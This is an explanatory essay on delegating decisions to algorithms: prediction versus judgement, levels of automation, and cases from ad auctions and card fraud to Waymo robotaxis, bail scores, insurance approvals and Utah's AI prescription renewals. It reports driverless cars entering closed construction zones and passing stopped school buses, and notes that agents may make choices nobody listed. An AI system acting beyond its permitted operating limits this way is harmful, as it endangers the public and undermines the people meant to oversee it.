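# Handing decisions to algorithms: what has been delegated, how to judge it, and what may follow

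## What it means to hand a decision to an algorithm

Delegating a decision to an algorithm means letting a computer procedure make a choice that a person or an organisation would otherwise make. Banks do this when software approves or refuses a card payment. Newer systems also carry out longer tasks. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) mentions Pactum, whose software negotiates with many suppliers for firms such as Walmart. Some of these systems follow rules that people wrote, and others use statistical patterns in past cases. Economists, engineers and lawyers have all studied this kind of delegation, and a few terms cover most of their disagreements.

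### One loan application

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Her application form and a credit bureau supply data on her income, debts and missed payments. A formula turns the data into a score, a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to default, or stop repaying. Her score corresponds to an 8 per cent chance of default. The bank has set its threshold, the level of risk at which its decision changes, at 10 per cent, so the software approves the loan and the bank pays the money into her account. Lenders used scores like this for decades before anyone called them AI.

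Of all this, only the score is a prediction. Nothing in the figure of 8 per cent settles whether to lend. The threshold came from somewhere else, from somebody's view of what the bank gains when a borrower repays and what it loses when she doesn't. If a default costs the bank nine times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of default. A more cautious bank, or a public lender that wanted to reach poorer borrowers, could take the same score for the same woman and decide differently. (Setting a threshold well is harder than this sum suggests, partly because the lender's mistakes also cost the applicants something.)

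The same software can either recommend a decision or make it. In one bank, it displays "approve" to a loan officer, who then makes up her own mind. In another, it releases the money itself. Only the second bank has handed over the decision, even though both use the same data, score and threshold. An officer who presses "approve" every time the software suggests it falls somewhere between the two, and many of the problems with delegated decisions come from cases like hers.

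### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb formalized the split between the score and the threshold. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information. They use "judgement" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean finding out how good or bad each action would be in each situation that might arise.

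Textbook decision theory has a person choose an action x whose payoff u(x, θ) depends on θ, the unknown state of the world. A prediction s changes the odds that the person assigns to the possible states, from F(θ) to F(θ | s), and the person then picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Agrawal and his co-authors drop the textbook assumption that u is given. In their account, somebody has to work it out, which takes time and effort. A bank that knew for certain whether a card payment was honest or fraudulent would know whether to accept it. When it is unsure, it needs to know what it costs to refuse an honest customer and what it costs to let a thief through, and a better fraud detector supplies neither figure. They make the same point about a medical scan. Software might give a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign,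 a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Whether to do a biopsy depends on what a biopsy, or doing nothing, would mean in each case. They leave open whether the radiologist or a doctor later in the patient's care should judge that.

A small version of their model, with numbers added here for illustration, shows how much each half depends on the other. A person can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that gains 10 if it suits the circumstances and loses 12 if it doesn't. Two sets of circumstances are equally likely, and before thinking it through, the person believes the risky action has an even chance of suiting each.

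- A perfect prediction of the circumstances, with no judgement, is worth nothing. The person knows which situation has arisen but not what the risky action would do in it, and an even bet between +10 and −12 is worse than 0.
- Judgement alone, if it were free, would be worth 2.5. One time in four the risky action turns out to suit both sets of circumstances, and then no forecast is necessary.
- Both together are worth 5, since half the time the person learns that the risky action suits the situation at hand.

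In the full model, judgement takes time, and better judgement generally makes prediction more valuable. The exception is when judgement is so easy that the person would have thought through both situations anyway. A forecast then mainly saves them that effort, so prediction and judgement become substitutes.

Agrawal and his co-authors assume in their model that only people can supply judgement. They thought this reasonable because, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings, no AI of the time could infer what a person wanted. They were writing before the current generation of language models, and software that infers what people want may yet weaken the assumption. Prediction and judgement remain distinct either way, because an estimate of default risk doesn't include the payoffs, whoever or whatever supplies them.

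### Rules, scores, machine learning and agents

"Algorithm" covers several kinds of system, and they go wrong in different ways. The oldest kind uses hand-written rules. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers mostly had experts write down rules for a computer to follow. This produced very good chess programs and guided factory robots in tightly controlled settings, but by the 1980s it was clear that such rules did not work in messier surroundings. Public offices still use simple versions of them. According to the digital-rights publication GISWatch, Polish job centres ran a system from 2014 to 2019 that scored each piece of information about an unemployed person from 0 to 8, and the total determined what help that person could apply for.

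A statistical score can look the same from outside, but its points come from past outcomes. An analyst fits a formula to records of earlier borrowers and keeps the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who didn't. In machine learning, a program learns from examples which patterns in the data go with which outcomes, including patterns that nobody could have written down. People recognise faces easily without being able to explain how, and a program can learn to do it from enough photographs with matching names. Statistical scoring and machine learning overlap; textbooks on machine learning, for example, include ordinary linear regression.

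An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions such as searching, paying or writing code. Trumpler and colleagues contrast agents with software that only produces predictions or recommendations for a person to interpret. An agent can break a broad objective into smaller tasks and revise the plan as it goes, so a person who delegates to one may be handing over many choices, including some that nobody listed beforehand.

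### Why some decisions moved before others

Many prediction techniques are old. According to Agrawal and colleagues, faster computers and improvements in data collection, data storage and prediction methods made prediction good and cheap enough to use for tasks that nobody had thought of as prediction, such as driving.

When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it and place a higher value on whatever they use with it. From the late 1970s, for example, spreadsheets took over the slow work of recalculating figures and made accountants and analysts far more productive. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), an earlier post by the same economists on the blog Digitopoly, applied this argument to medicine. Cheaper prediction would lead to more frequent diagnosis, and so to more demand for people to discuss with patients their feelings about a treatment's risks and side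 effects.

That explains why judgement becomes more valuable, but not why some decisions went entirely to machines while others stayed with people. The 2019 chapter is more useful here. A machine can take over a decision once it can tell which situation has arisen and someone can specify in advance what to do in it. Automated trains came well before automated cars because a train on its track meets few situations. Better prediction made automated cars feasible because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation. The card payment fits the same pattern, since there are two possible actions and the same question comes up all day. The biopsy does not, because the right answer may depend on how a particular patient feels about surgery.

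Agrawal and his co-authors speculate that machines may handle both common and very rare situations, leaving people those in between. Common situations go to the machine because people already know the best response. Very rare ones may go too, because if nobody can foresee them or work out a good response, the best available policy is a fixed default, which a machine can apply as well as a person can. People would keep the situations that a system can recognise but that come up too seldom for anyone to have settled the answer beforehand. This middle group may shrink, because once people exercise judgement in such cases, others can study what they do and program it.

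An organisation's decision to delegate to an algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm decides better than a person would. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show in a model that people will delegate some decisions even where human input would have improved them. This can be reasonable if judgement takes time. A bank, for example, might accept slightly worse decisions on small loans to save its officers time.

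### How far the system goes

Between a screen that displays a score and software that pays out money there are many intermediate arrangements. The usual reference is Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who set out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. A ten-step ladder of this kind, in plain language, appears in FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard. Below its first useful step the computer offers no help at all. The other nine steps reduce to four levels:

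| Level | Steps on the ladder | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | It lays out all the options, or narrows them to a few | The officer sees the score and the loan terms on offer |
| The system recommends | It suggests one option, or carries it out once the user approves | The screen shows "approve" and waits for the officer |
| The system acts unless stopped | It gives the user a limited time to veto | The bank pays out at five o'clock unless the officer objects |
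| The system acts alone | It acts and reports afterwards, reports only in some cases, or acts with no human involvement | The bank pays out, and the officer may read about it later |

Moving from the second level to the third takes little engineering but has large effects. If the loan officer is ill or distracted, the loan is held up at the second level but goes through at the third. The FAA standard advises designers to stop at suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, and accepts high levels of automation where there is little of either. This advice is sensible, but it depends on people weighing the suggestions they receive.

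### Authority and autonomy

People may not weigh an algorithm's recommendation even when the rules require them to. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish a system's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. If a bank requires a loan officer to decide every loan but she signs whatever the software suggests, the software has almost complete autonomy despite having no formal authority.

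Polish job centres used a system that placed each unemployed person in one of three groups, based on 24 pieces of data. About 30 per cent landed in the third group, to whom local offices offered little in practice. The government had intended the result as advice, and clerks could overrule it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 case in 100, mainly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

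Staff may rarely reject a computer's choice because they have stopped thinking, or because the choice is nearly always right. The second explanation is hard to believe in Poland, where the government's own evaluation found that 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Offices would not answer that way if they found the computer's choice convincing 99 times out of 100. In many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person expected.

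There is also a theoretical reason to expect attention to fade. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that gives the final say to either a person or an AI. The person can put effort into finding out which option is best, and effort is measured as the chance of succeeding. In the simplest version of the model, a person with no AI puts in an effort of 1. An AI is then added that identifies the organisation's best option 80 per cent of the time. If the AI has the final say, the person's effort falls to 0.2, because their work so rarely matters. If the person has the final say, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to them as their own favourite, effort falls less, to 0.6.

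Athey and her co-authors describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel", and in some versions of their model the organisation does better with an AI less reliable than the best it could have had. These results come from modelling an idealised worker, not from measurements. The model also leaves out the haste and fear that AlgorithmWatch reported in Poland, both of which would push in the same direction. To find out how much its software really decides, a bank will learn little from its written procedures and more from counting how often officers disagreed with the software and checking what happened when they did.

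### Questions for judging a handover

Somebody who has to decide whether a bank, a hospital or a ministry should delegate a decision can take the questions in roughly this order:

1. What do algorithms already decide in this field, and how do they get from data to action? Setting a fare is a different matter from deciding about someone's loan, job, medical care or bail.
2. What exactly does the system predict, and what does each kind of error cost, and to whom?
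3. Does it decide better than the people who do the work now? The bank will find this hard to check, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
4. Which cases should people keep, and who may overrule the system?
5. What happens in a recession, or once applicants learn what raises a score?
6. Who answers for a mistake, what explanation can the refused applicant demand, and who hears her appeal?
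7. If the system is an agent that can spend money or sign contracts, what limits its actions, and who can stop it?
8. Which of the loan officer's remaining skills could go the same way, and how good is the evidence for that?

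## Decisions algorithms already make in markets, online platforms and transport

In advertising, retail, finance and transport, software now makes individual decisions that nobody reviews. People still set the software's goals and limits, and they judge it mostly by its overall results. All of these systems divide prediction from judgement, though the division is harder to see when a decision takes less than a second.

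### An advertising auction

When someone types "running shoes" into a search engine, the company auctions the advertising space before the results appear. Search engines and other websites hold auctions like this billions of times a day. A typical one has four steps:

1. The system collects the adverts whose owners want to reach people searching for those words. It drops any that break its rules or have used up their budget.
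2. A model trained on past clicks predicts how likely this user is to click on each advert.
3. The system multiplies each advertiser's bid, the most it will pay for a click, by the predicted click rate. This gives the value of showing the advert once.
4. The advert with the highest value wins, and its owner pays only if the user clicks.

Suppose three shops compete for one space:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Bid × click rate |
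|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4.00 | 1% | 4p |
| B | £2.00 | 3% | 6p |
| C | £1.00 | 5% | 5p |

B wins, although A bid twice as much. Under one common pricing rule, B pays the lowest bid that would still have matched C, which is 5p divided by 0.03, or £1.67 a click. (Real systems also consider things like the quality of the page behind the advert, and some auctions charge the winner its full bid.)

Software predicts the click rate, and advertisers bid according to what they think a click is worth. Many advertisers now let software set the bid too. If a shop tells the software that a sale is worth £40, and the software predicts that 5 per cent of clicks will lead to a sale, it bids £2 per click. The shop still sets the value of a sale and its total budget, while the platform sets the auction's rules and decides which products to ban from advertising.

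A wrong prediction costs the platform little. If B's true click rate is 2 per cent, C should have won, and the platform earns about 3.3p from the showing instead of 4p. After a few thousand showings, B will have received fewer clicks than predicted, and the model lowers its estimate.

### Ranking posts and films

A social network may have thousands of recent posts to show a user next, and a film service has thousands of titles. Large recommenders usually narrow these down in two stages. A quick, rough model picks a few hundred candidates, such as posts from accounts the user follows or films that people with similar histories finished. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to like each candidate, comment on it, watch it to the end or hide it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each candidate and sorts the candidates by total. Simple rules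 then adjust the list, for example by separating two posts from the same account.

The weights affect the ranking as much as the predictions do. Suppose a like counts for 1 point, a comment for 10 and hiding a post for −20. A post about parking charges with a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 3 per cent chance of a comment and a 0.1 per cent chance of being hidden scores 0.38 points. A holiday photograph for which the chances are 25, 0.5 and 0.5 per cent scores 0.20, so the parking post ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a comment to 1, the scores become 0.11 and 0.16 and the photograph ranks first, although the predictions have not changed.

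Staff choose the weights, usually by trying a new set on a random sample of users and comparing how long they stay and whether they come back. These experiments are good at measuring effects that show up within weeks, but much worse at detecting whether people later regret the time they spent.

### Splitting a share order

In large share trades, a fund manager typically still decides what to buy, and an algorithm decides how to buy it. Suppose a pension fund wants 200,000 shares in a company of which about 2 million trade each day. If it buys them all at once, it exhausts the cheapest sellers and pushes the price up against itself. If it waits too long, the price may rise for other reasons. A textbook version of the problem picks the schedule that minimises

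expected cost + λ × variance of cost

where λ is a number for how much the fund dislikes uncertainty. The algorithm can estimate both costs from past trading, but it needs somebody to supply λ, often by choosing "urgent" or "patient" from a menu.

One popular approach spreads an order over the day in proportion to the market's usual trading volume. If 12 per cent of a day's trading normally happens in the first half-hour, an algorithm buying 200,000 shares aims to buy 24,000 of them then. It splits these into orders of a few hundred shares. For each order, it either offers a price and waits for a seller or pays the slightly higher price that a seller is already asking. It also varies the size and timing of the orders so that other traders can't easily spot a large buyer.

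The fund sets the total to buy, the deadline, a maximum price and often a cap on its share of the market's trading. Afterwards it compares the average price it paid with the price when the order began. A single small order has little effect on the market, but many algorithms selling at once can contribute to a crash.

### Setting a price

The simplest pricing software follows a rule such as "charge 1 per cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than cost plus 10 per cent". More elaborate software estimates how many people would buy at each price. Suppose a kettle costs a shop £20, and the software predicts weekly sales of 100 at £30, 80 at £33 and 55 at £36. The weekly profits would be £1,000, £1,040 and £880, so the software sets the price at £33. It can repeat the calculation for every product in the catalogue whenever costs or rivals' prices change.

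Past sales can mislead a pricing algorithm. Hotels charge the most in the weeks when demand is highest, so a naive model fitted to their records will wrongly predict that raising prices attracts guests. Sellers can correct for this by varying some prices at random and seeing how sales change.

An airline should sell a seat for £100 today only if that is more than it can expect to earn by holding the seat for a passenger who would pay more later. If the later fare is £250 and the software estimates a 35 per cent chance of needing the seat for such a passenger, holding it is worth £87.50 on average, so the airline should take the £100.

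People give pricing software the costs, the minimum and maximum prices, and a list of competitors to track. Those competitors may use similar software, which in some conditions can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. Shoppers are also beginning to use software agents of their own.

### Blocking a card payment

When someone pays by card, the shop's bank sends the details through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which has a second or two to answer. The issuing bank's software compares the payment with the customer's history and with known frauds. The comparison covers the amount, the type of shop, the country, the device, and how long ago and how far away the customer last used the card. A model uses the results to estimate the probability of fraud.

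The best threshold for refusing a payment depends on the amount. Suppose the bank loses the whole payment if it is fraudulent, and values the annoyance and lost fee from refusing an honest customer at £3. Refusing a £60 payment is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds 3 ÷ 63, or 4.8 per cent. For a £600 payment, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. A bank that worries more about stranding travellers would use a figure above £3.

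For doubtful cases, many banks add a cheaper option and ask the customer to confirm the payment on a phone. The bank also learns from the reply, often within a minute, whether its suspicion was right, which makes fraud models much easier to check than loan models.

### Driverless taxis

The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, and the car decides nearly everything else, including when to pull out, how much room to give a cyclist and whether to brake for a shape at the kerb. Its sensors locate nearby objects, and its software predicts where each will be in the next few seconds and picks a path and speed, many times a second. Engineers class these cars as Level 4, which means that they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under set conditions, such as in certain areas and weather.

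Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It operated in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week earlier in 2026, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024. The most precise count covers California, where Waymo must report to the state's utilities regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 rides for September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

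People still help with some of these rides. In unusual situations the car can contact a human agent, who Waymo says gives it extra information about its surroundings. California's data show 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. Federal crash records do not distinguish such advice from remote driving, so outsiders cannot use them to check how much the remote staff do.

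The company chooses where to offer rides, within limits that regulators set. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. It updated its rules in April 2026, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the update the most significant since 2018. The new rules allow citations for moving violations and require companies to respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Local officials can also close an area to the cars during an emergency.

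### Whether driverless taxis crash less often

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of what human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously hurt or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
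| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The miles driven are too few to judge deaths separately. Human drivers in the cities where independent researchers have studied Waymo would be expected to have only about six fatal crashes over that distance.

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32 per cent of all injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used these methods.

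Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), took a different approach to the reporting problem in their preprint *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. That gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places (margin of error 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that rate was based on two crashes.

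In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures work out at 76 per cent fewer. Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS one is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area. The two also cover different years. Even if Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is compared with the lower human benchmark, its cars have about half as many injury crashes per mile. It therefore looks secure that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the reduction is much less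 certain.

Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than those of drivers overall, and its bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, they were 86 and 90 per cent lower.

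### Objections to the comparison

All these benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. Waymo uses an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road, and the safety researcher Phil Koopman proposes a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the circumstances. Nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether the cars reduce injuries on its streets, if their passengers would otherwise have travelled with average drivers. But the passengers might have taken a taxi instead, and Waymo says no public data exist to calculate a comparable crash rate for taxi drivers.

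Empty cars also lower the injury figures for driverless cars. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering every operator that reports to the federal government, compared the share of crashes that injured someone. That share was 66 per cent for human drivers, 28 per cent for driverless cars overall and 44 per cent for driverless cars with someone aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they open have fallen as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, but it does not show how much safer the passengers are.

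Other critics distrust the source of the research. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* notes that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research that the company highlights. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the cars do far better than human drivers on a wide range of measures. The IIHS study answers part of the criticism, but it still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that the companies wrote. Jang's findings give reason to treat those reports with care. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model that read the companies' written accounts agreed in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to study the more serious rear-end crashes. In these crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth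 as often as they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

Other companies do not publish their mileage, so this evidence does not show how often their cars crash. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) identifies the missing mileage as the main obstacle to comparing them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions that federal safety officials opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but that does not establish how often the car crashes.

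Waymo's own results don't cover freeways, where people do about a quarter of their driving. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Within a week the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended its freeway rides in other states too. The Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, so it would not have counted towards a crash rate. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists similar earlier failures, including cars that entered flooded streets and passed school buses with their stop arms out. Crash rates on familiar streets are a poor guide to how a car will behave in situations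 it has rarely met.

### Fast feedback, many repetitions, small losses

Companies could hand over these decisions partly because mistakes usually show up quickly and cost little:

| Decision | When a mistake shows | Usual cost of one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Which advert to show | Hours to days, as clicks come in | A fraction of a penny |
| Which post or film comes first | Seconds for a skipped item, months or never for regret | A little of someone's time |
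| When to place part of a share order | Minutes to hours | A slightly worse price |
| What to charge | Days or weeks | Some profit, or a customer |
| Whether to block a payment | Minutes if the customer replies, weeks if a fraud appears on a statement | The payment, or an annoyed customer |
| How a taxi moves | At once for a collision | Often a dent that insurance covers, occasionally an injury or a death |

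With this many decisions, a company can test a change on a sample of cases and keep it if the totals improve, even if nobody can explain any single decision. Human review of every case is also impractical. An advertising auction, for example, finishes before the page loads, which is too fast for staff to study it.

Recommenders fit this pattern least well. Companies learn immediately what people click on but almost nothing about whether a month of recommendations left someone better informed or more miserable, so they can improve their measured results for years while missing the harm. Driverless taxis partly fit the pattern. Minor collisions are frequent enough to measure and insurers can price them, but deaths are irreversible and so rare that the taxis have not yet driven enough miles to measure the death rate.

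Repetition also helps less when the mistakes are connected. Human drivers make separate errors, but one fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that meets the same kind of roadworks. A wrong cost in a shop's pricing software can likewise misprice a whole catalogue before anyone arrives at work. In principle, a company can repair such a fault everywhere at once. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, but the November incidents happened after that repair.

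## Decisions about individuals: loans, jobs, medical care, benefits and bail

Wrongly refusing someone a loan, a job or an operation does far more harm than showing them a badly chosen advert, and the organisation may never discover the mistake. Partly for that reason, many banks, courts and insurers keep a named person formally responsible for such decisions, though that person's involvement ranges from holding a full hearing to clicking a button.

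### From parole tables to credit scores

In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He compared the men who broke parole with those who didn't, using 21 factors such as age, work record and father's nationality. Each man got one point for every factor on which he belonged to a group that had broken parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5 per cent broke parole, compared with 76 per cent of those with four or fewer. Some of the factors were matters of opinion, such as a prisoner's social type, which could be "hobo" or "ne'er-do-well".

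From 1933 Illinois employed staff to calculate these scores for its parole board, which still made the decisions. In the 1970s federal parole officials went further and drew up a table that gave a range of months to serve for each combination of offence seriousness and risk score. Examiners could depart from the range if they explained why.

Lenders had more cases and a clearer measure of success. Fair, Isaac and Company, now called FICO, began selling scoring formulas to lenders in the late 1950s, each fitted to one lender's customers. In the 1970s Congress banned several kinds of discrimination in lending, and the rules that followed expressly allowed statistically sound scores, which gave lenders a legal reason to prefer a formula to a loan officer's impression. In 1989 FICO introduced a general score based on credit bureau files, which any lender could buy. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie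 Mac, which buy many American mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting. A lender could type in an application and learn within minutes whether the companies were likely to buy the loan.

### Loans without an underwriter

Software often decides applications for credit cards, shop instalment plans and small personal loans without an underwriter, the employee who judges whether a loan is safe enough to make. It approves or refuses the application, or refers it to staff. Managers sign the policy that sets the threshold for approval, but nobody signs the individual decision. Upstart, an American online lender, reported that about nine in ten of its loans in 2024 were fully automated.

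People have a larger role in mortgage decisions. Even when Fannie Mae's software returns "Approve/Eligible", an underwriter at the lender still checks payslips, the house's valuation and anything that looks odd. If it returns "Refer with Caution", the lender can have an underwriter assess the application by hand or turn it down.

American lenders may reject loan applications automatically, as long as they tell applicants the main reasons. European Union law restricts decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't escape the restriction by adding an employee who always follows the score.

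### Job applications

Large employers usually receive applications through software that stores and sorts them. Suppose 400 people apply for an accounting job. The form asks whether they have an accounting qualification and the right to work in the country, and the software immediately rejects the 90 who answer no to either question. It then extracts job titles, skills and dates from the other 310 CVs, compares these details with the job description and ranks the applicants. Older products count matching keywords, while newer ones use language models that can recognise "prepared year-end accounts" as relevant experience.

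A recruiter opens the 40 top-ranked CVs and invites eight of those applicants to interview. Nobody reads the other 270 ranked CVs. The employer can truthfully say that its software rejected only the 90 applicants who failed a fixed requirement, although a low rank ruled out three times as many.

### Bail

American courts must decide soon after an arrest whether to release the accused until trial, and many give the judge a risk score. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal record. It produces separate scores for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence.

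The arithmetic can be done by hand. In scoring the risk that a defendant will miss court, a pending charge adds 1 point, a previous conviction adds 1, and a missed hearing more than two years ago adds 1. One missed hearing in the past two years adds 2, and two or more add 4. A man with a pending charge, a previous conviction and one missed hearing last year has 4 points out of 7, which converts to 4 on the final scale of 1 to 6.

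Local officials use their judgement to draw up a separate table that turns the scores into advice, such as release with text-message reminders or with regular check-ins. Two counties can therefore give the same man different advice. Court staff put the scores and the advice in a report. The judge reads it and hears the lawyers before signing the order, and may ignore the report entirely. Kentucky lets court officers release some people with low scores and minor charges before a judge sees them, but only a judge can keep someone in jail until trial.

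### Approving treatment

Health insurers often require doctors to get approval before an expensive treatment. Software compares the request with the insurer's rules and may approve it immediately if it meets them. Otherwise a nurse usually reviews it, and a doctor who works for the insurer signs any refusal on medical grounds. Federal rules require a qualified clinician to review such refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

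A doctor may sign off on a decision prepared by software with very little review. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that software at the insurer Cigna picked out payment claims, which its doctors then refused in batches. The doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay doctors faster.

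Traditional, government-run Medicare seldom required doctors to get approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to check requests for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors who don't request approval in advance face a review before Medicare pays. Under the pilot's rules, software can help to approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing one. The companies that employ these clinicians earn a share of what they save Medicare, so they profit from refusals.

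### Benefit claims

Benefit agencies use software to calculate payments and to choose which claims to check. Britain's Universal Credit takes most employees' earnings from tax records and recalculates their payment every month. If someone earns too much, the payment falls to zero and no official has to make a decision. This automatic refusal follows a fixed rule and involves no prediction.

Benefits agencies mostly use scores to decide whom to investigate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments, and France's family benefits agency scores households on how likely it is to have overpaid them. In both countries, an official examines each flagged case and decides. Michigan's software made fraud findings on unemployment benefits by itself between 2013 and 2015, and the state later had to reverse tens of thousands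 of them.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

The rules on bail and insurance mostly guard against wrong refusals. With prescriptions, a wrong approval can also injure someone, since a drug that suited a patient last year may be dangerous after a new illness. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system could legally take part in renewal decisions. The AI belongs to Doctronic, which also sells video appointments with doctors.

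Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited trial. In its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. The state gave similar protection to any clinician who relies on the AI and serves only as the named prescriber, so a renewal can carry the name of a clinician who played no part in the decision.

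A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
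4. The software applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI must escalate any case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing complications. Under the agreement, it turns people away by itself only if it can't confirm who they are or read their prescription. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send back any renewal. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the initial price as $4 per renewal.

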